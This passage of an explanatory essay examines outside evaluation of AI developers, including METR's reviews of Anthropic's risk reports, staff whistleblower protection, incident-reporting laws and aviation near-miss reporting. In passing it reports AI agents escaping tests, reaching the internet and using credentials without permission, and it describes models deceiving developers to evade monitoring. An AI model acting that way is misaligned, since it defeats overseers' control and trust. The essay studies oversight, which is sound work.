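Evidence from the following weeks is mixed. The escapes that OpenAI disclosed in late September show that detection was still incomplete. OpenAI responded much more strongly than it had in June, pausing training and canceling a release. But executives made those decisions under intense public attention, so their choices are weak evidence of how on-call staff would handle an ambiguous alert on an ordinary Saturday.

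## Outside review, protection for staff and legal duties to report

Even a rater who had no part in a release is paid by the company that made it. Outsiders have less reason to defend the release, but they usually know less and see only what the company shows them. The best public evidence of what outsiders can add comes from the nonprofit evaluator METR, which has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025.

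### What METR found in Anthropic's reports

In February 2026, Anthropic judged there was a very low risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research. Opus 4.6 was too capable for most of the relevant tests to be useful, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key survey question was whether the model, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

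METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several faults in the survey. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Employees who put the chance at 45% and at 0.1% would have ticked the same box, so the answers couldn't show that the risk was very low. Anthropic also told staff at the start of the survey that it would use the survey to help decide whether the model had crossed a safety threshold, and one heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

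Five of the 16 employees first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had decided that this person was "clearly answering something different", and METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no.

Questioning only the employees who give worrying answers is like rerunning only the tests that a model fails. Suppose that 4 of 16 employees think the threshold is within reach and the other 12 don't, and that a quarter of each group misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. Six people will then give worrying answers, three of them by mistake. If the company follows up with only those six, it will correct the three mistakes but count three worried employees instead of four, because it will miss the one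 who gave a reassuring answer by mistake.

METR called this a minor issue and had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. Anthropic described the survey in the document it published with the model, so the staff answered before the release. They may have wanted the launch to go ahead, but they weren't yet defending a decision to approve it.

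METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate but agreed with its conclusion. METR based this agreement on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. Much of that evidence didn't exist when Anthropic published its rating.

The review did not change the rating. METR expected Anthropic to correct its description of the survey and prepared a second version of the review on that assumption. It published both versions on May 8, about three months after Opus 4.6 reached the public, so the review improved the record of the decision but came too late to affect it. By then Anthropic had given some organizations the more capable Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

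In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, first in a February 11 version and then in a revised version received on March 3. METR also examined the five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public and found that the company had wrongly labeled one of them as intellectual property, which readers of the public version could not have known.

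#### The August report

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

The private version of Anthropic's report was less certain than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate of just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two "seems plausible". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested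 that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

An estimate of 1.97 is below the threshold of two, so the public statement may have been correct. But if the estimate has a standard error of 0.2, there is about a 44% chance that the true figure is above two, and a reader who saw only "not yet" would not know how close it was.

The staff who wrote the private version don't seem to have discounted anything, since they recorded that they might have crossed the threshold. The certainty appeared only in the public version. Someone comparing severity ratings would therefore have found nothing wrong, and only someone who had read both versions could have noticed the difference.

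Anthropic soon moved closer to METR's view. In the week METR published its review, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed it. On November 10, Anthropic amended the filing to say it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected rather than what it had observed. METR may have influenced the change, but Anthropic's models had also improved since July, and a company selling shares can be sued for misleading investors.

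### Access, redactions and money

METR could do this work only because Anthropic let it. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of both METR's review of the February report and the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but it did not block or redact either. METR made small changes to the October review after hearing from the company but kept all its conclusions. A reviewer who knows that a company can block her work may still soften it in advance, and readers couldn't tell from the absence of redactions.

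METR had much deeper access for its study of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. From August 12 to October 29, Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and interviews with researchers. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

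The reason for withholding the details is sensible, because a detailed account of how to speed up AI research might well speed it up elsewhere. But withholding them also means that the public has to trust METR instead of Anthropic. That is an improvement if METR is more independent, but readers can't check METR's reasoning any better than they could check Anthropic's.

Zvi Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the board, also had the authority to request an external review of the August report but had not done so. METR conducted its reviews of that report under agreements with the company. The trust could make its power more useful by requesting a review of every report by default, so that no trustee would have to signal distrust by asking for one.

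In October 2026, Anthropic gave METR considerably more freedom. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that there were six evaluators and that the company could not veto their findings. Evaluators working inside the company could hear about an incident within days and question the staff involved before anyone writes an official account.

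In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those people. Gyges compares this with accounting, where living with or dating someone at the audited company would normally disqualify an auditor.

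The criticism about authority is hard to answer, since METR can't make Anthropic change a rating or stop a test. The criticism about independence is weaker than it was when Gyges wrote in September, because METR has since said publicly that Anthropic may have crossed a threshold the company said it had not reached. But an evaluator who admires a model's developers may still share their early optimism about the model, and the experiments on failing products suggest that optimism matters at least as much as responsibility for the launch.

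Funding is a further problem. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what these evaluators may see or how they should report it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better than paying its own evaluator.

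A large experiment supports Anthropic on this point. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to change the rules for a random half of 473 plants. The regulator assigned auditors to these plants at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less. Because the experiment changed several rules at once, it can't show how much the funding alone mattered.

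Evaluators can also attack a company's safety systems instead of reading its reports. METR's *Updates* lists two such three-week exercises in 2026, against the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. Both exposed new weaknesses. Staff will find it harder to dismiss an attack they can repeat than an outsider's opinion of their reasoning.

### Staff who carry bad news

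Outside evaluators often learn from employees what questions to ask. In October 2026, a dispute at OpenAI raised doubts about how freely employees can talk.

OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), the company first told The Wall Street Journal that the researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) reports that on October 9 the company called the matter a "significant breach of trust" and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

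The researchers gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts online. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He replied that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

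Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not disclosed what information the researchers shared or which rule they broke. Both sides could be partly right if the job required contact with evaluators and the rules for that contact were unclear.

The effect on colleagues doesn't depend on who is right. The three feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. Suppose that ten employees know about a problem and each has a 30% chance of mentioning it to an evaluator. The evaluator has a 97% chance of hearing about it. If fear cuts each employee's chance to 5%, the evaluator's chance falls to 40%.

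A company can reduce this fear by listing what staff may tell an evaluator and having the evaluator sign the confidentiality agreement. An employee who shares something on the list then can't be accused of leaking. For anything not on the list, she should be able to get a decision within a day from someone outside the team under review.

#### Internal channels and whistleblower protection

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to disparage the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. It dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced AI*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protected them too little, because those laws mostly cover people who report illegal acts and many of the risks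 of AI were not yet regulated.

In mid-2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared seven developers and found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. Even a published policy reveals little about how a developer handles complaints. Developers rarely publish how many concerns their staff raise, how long they take to respond or how often a concern changes a decision.

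California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has protected some of these employees since January 1, 2026. It covers staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their superiors, or colleagues with the power to investigate. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

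Large developers must also run an anonymous channel, update the person who made the report every month, and pass reports and responses to the company's officers and directors at least every quarter. The reports therefore reach senior leaders even if a middle manager who approved the release would prefer to close the matter.

SB 53's protection for staff has large gaps. It doesn't cover an engineer whose job has nothing to do with safety, and a tester worried about a chatbot's flattery would struggle to describe it as a catastrophic risk. The list of people to whom an employee may report also leaves out METR and other private evaluators, so the law would not clearly protect an employee for what she told METR, even if the company had hired METR to question her.

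The European Union's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. Staff can also report anonymously to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable models.

### What the law requires in December 2026

SB 53 requires companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report critical safety incidents, which the act divides into four types. The first is death or injury that results from someone obtaining or altering a model's weights without permission. The second is death or injury that results from the developer losing control of a model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring,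 outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach with a shorter deadline, and is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly, including a single death or serious harm to one person's health. Its code of practice, which most leading developers have signed, sets specific deadlines that start when the company becomes aware that its model was involved or was reasonably likely to have been involved.

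| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Models used only inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an authority such as the police | Covered |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Probably covered, as its definitions largely follow California's |
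| EU AI Act and code of practice | Serious incident | 2 days for major disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious security breach, 10 for a death, 15 for most other harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Mostly not covered |
| White House accord | None; companies promise safety teams and outside auditors | December 31, 2026 | None specified for incidents | Unclear |

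The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary. Its signatories, including Anthropic, pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported on December 3 that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire auditors by the end of the month, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by January 31, 2027. The companies will therefore choose their auditors before they know the standards.

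#### Models that never leave the company

An agent that breaks out of a test may run on a model that the public never uses. SB 53 covers this case better than the European rules do. Its definition of an incident doesn't require the model to have been released. Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

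The EU's duties begin when a company places a model on the European market. The act's preamble excludes models used only for internal processes, if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The code of practice also calls for companies to manage risks during development if they intend to sell the model. A research prototype that a company never plans to sell could be exempt from all of the European duties.

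These definitions fit the public cases poorly. The Hugging Face break-in killed nobody, and the prototype mainly responsible was not intended for release. California's fourth category might apply, but OpenAI's lawyers could dispute whether the agents had deceived their developer and whether catastrophic risk had materially increased. Anthropic's missing filters led to no known harm, so they were probably not an incident under any of these laws. If a chatbot encouraged one user to commit suicide, the company might have to tell the AI Office within ten days of learning about the model's role, but SB 53 would not require it to tell California.

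### Deadlines and the temptation to call an event minor

Under a duty to report, the launch team and its manager, who have a stake in the release, cannot decide to wait for more evidence once an event meets the definition. If developers had been required to notify an outside office within 72 hours whenever an agent reached the internet without permission, the OpenAI team that saw this happen in late May 2026 would have had to tell someone. The company's leaders would then probably have known about the message board well before July 5.

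Critics of mandatory reporting point out that it also gives a company a reason to decide that an event doesn't meet the definition, because a report can lead to an investigation, lawsuits and lost customers. Suppose reporting an incident would cost a company $20 million. If the company hid the incident and was found out, it would lose $200 million in business and pay a $1 million fine, the maximum for a violation of SB 53. A company that cared only about money would report the incident if the chance of discovery was above 20 ÷ 201, or about 10%. The fine hardly affects that figure. The chance that someone will talk matters more, so protection for staff and access for evaluators make the legal duty much stronger.

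A legislature can also reduce the penalties and bad publicity that discourage honest reporting. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in a 1994 economic model that people will report their own violations if the penalty for doing so is slightly lower than the penalty they could expect on average if they kept quiet. SB 53 partly does this by exempting incident reports from the state's public records law, which protects companies from bad publicity. But the exemption also prevents journalists from noticing when a company reports the same fault repeatedly.

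People also fail to report for less calculated reasons. In 2012, the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services found that hospitals' internal reporting systems had captured only about 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients. Staff didn't report most of the others because they didn't think of them as reportable. This is more like the confusion at OpenAI about whether agents on a server were a safety problem than like a cover-up. Liability doesn't explain it well, because staff have no reason to hide an event they don't recognize as an incident.

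A deadline also doesn't guarantee a complete report. A federal order required Cruise to report serious crashes involving its driverless cars within one day. After the October 2023 crash, the company's report left out that its car had dragged the pedestrian. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay the road safety regulator a $1.5 million penalty. Although the order forced Cruise to disclose the crash, people with a stake in the outcome still decided how to describe it.

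The case for deadlines is stronger than the case against them, as long as the trigger is something staff can observe. A trigger such as "an agent used credentials that nobody gave it" leaves much less room for argument than "materially increased catastrophic risk". The deadline should run from when staff have reason to suspect an event, as under the European code, because a team can put off "discovering" an incident by continuing to investigate.

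An outsider should also check the events that a company has rated as minor. Suppose a company rates 400 events as minor, and 20 of them should have been rated as more serious. An evaluator who reads 50 of the 400 at random has about a 94% chance of finding at least one of the 20. A legal duty to report can't provide this check by itself, because the agency sees only the events that the company reports.

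### Near misses in aviation

Airlines must report accidents and certain serious incidents to the National Transportation Safety Board immediately. The United States also runs a voluntary system for smaller problems, which began after a crash that an earlier warning might have prevented. On December 1, 1974, a TWA flight approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

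The Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting program in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports in 1976. NASA's staff remove identifying details before adding a report to a public database. A pilot who files within ten days can also avoid a fine or suspension, as long as the mistake was not deliberate or criminal, did not cause an accident and was not her second violation in five years. NASA has received more than two million reports.

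In 2001, Denmark's parliament required air traffic controllers and pilots to report certain incidents, and guaranteed confidentiality and freedom from punishment for most of them. The country's air traffic control service received 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before, according to a 2003 account by its safety official Peter Majgård Nørbjerg. Much of the increase came from the kinds of incidents that controllers had previously known about but not reported.

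Voluntary reports can't show how common a problem is, because nobody knows what share of events people report. A sudden rise in reports may mean that danger has increased or that people trust the reporting system more. An AI company would encourage silence if it rewarded teams for having few reports or panicked when reports rose.

AI law is weakest on near misses. Anthropic's missing filters and the message board that OpenAI's staff noticed in May could both have served as useful warnings to other developers, but no law clearly required anyone to share them. A reviewer who is committed to a release is also unlikely to volunteer a near miss, because the lack of visible harm gives her an easy reason to close it. A confidential system would let a colleague report it instead.

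Aviation's practice of removing names from reports would be difficult to copy because there are so few leading AI developers. An unnamed pilot could be any of many thousands, but a description of an unusual test environment could identify the company, and perhaps the one team that uses it. The body that receives the reports could wait until it has several similar ones from different developers, then publish a joint warning without the technical details. If a fault is urgent, though, the warning would need to go out before a second company has the same near miss, and the first company would have to accept that others will guess who it was.
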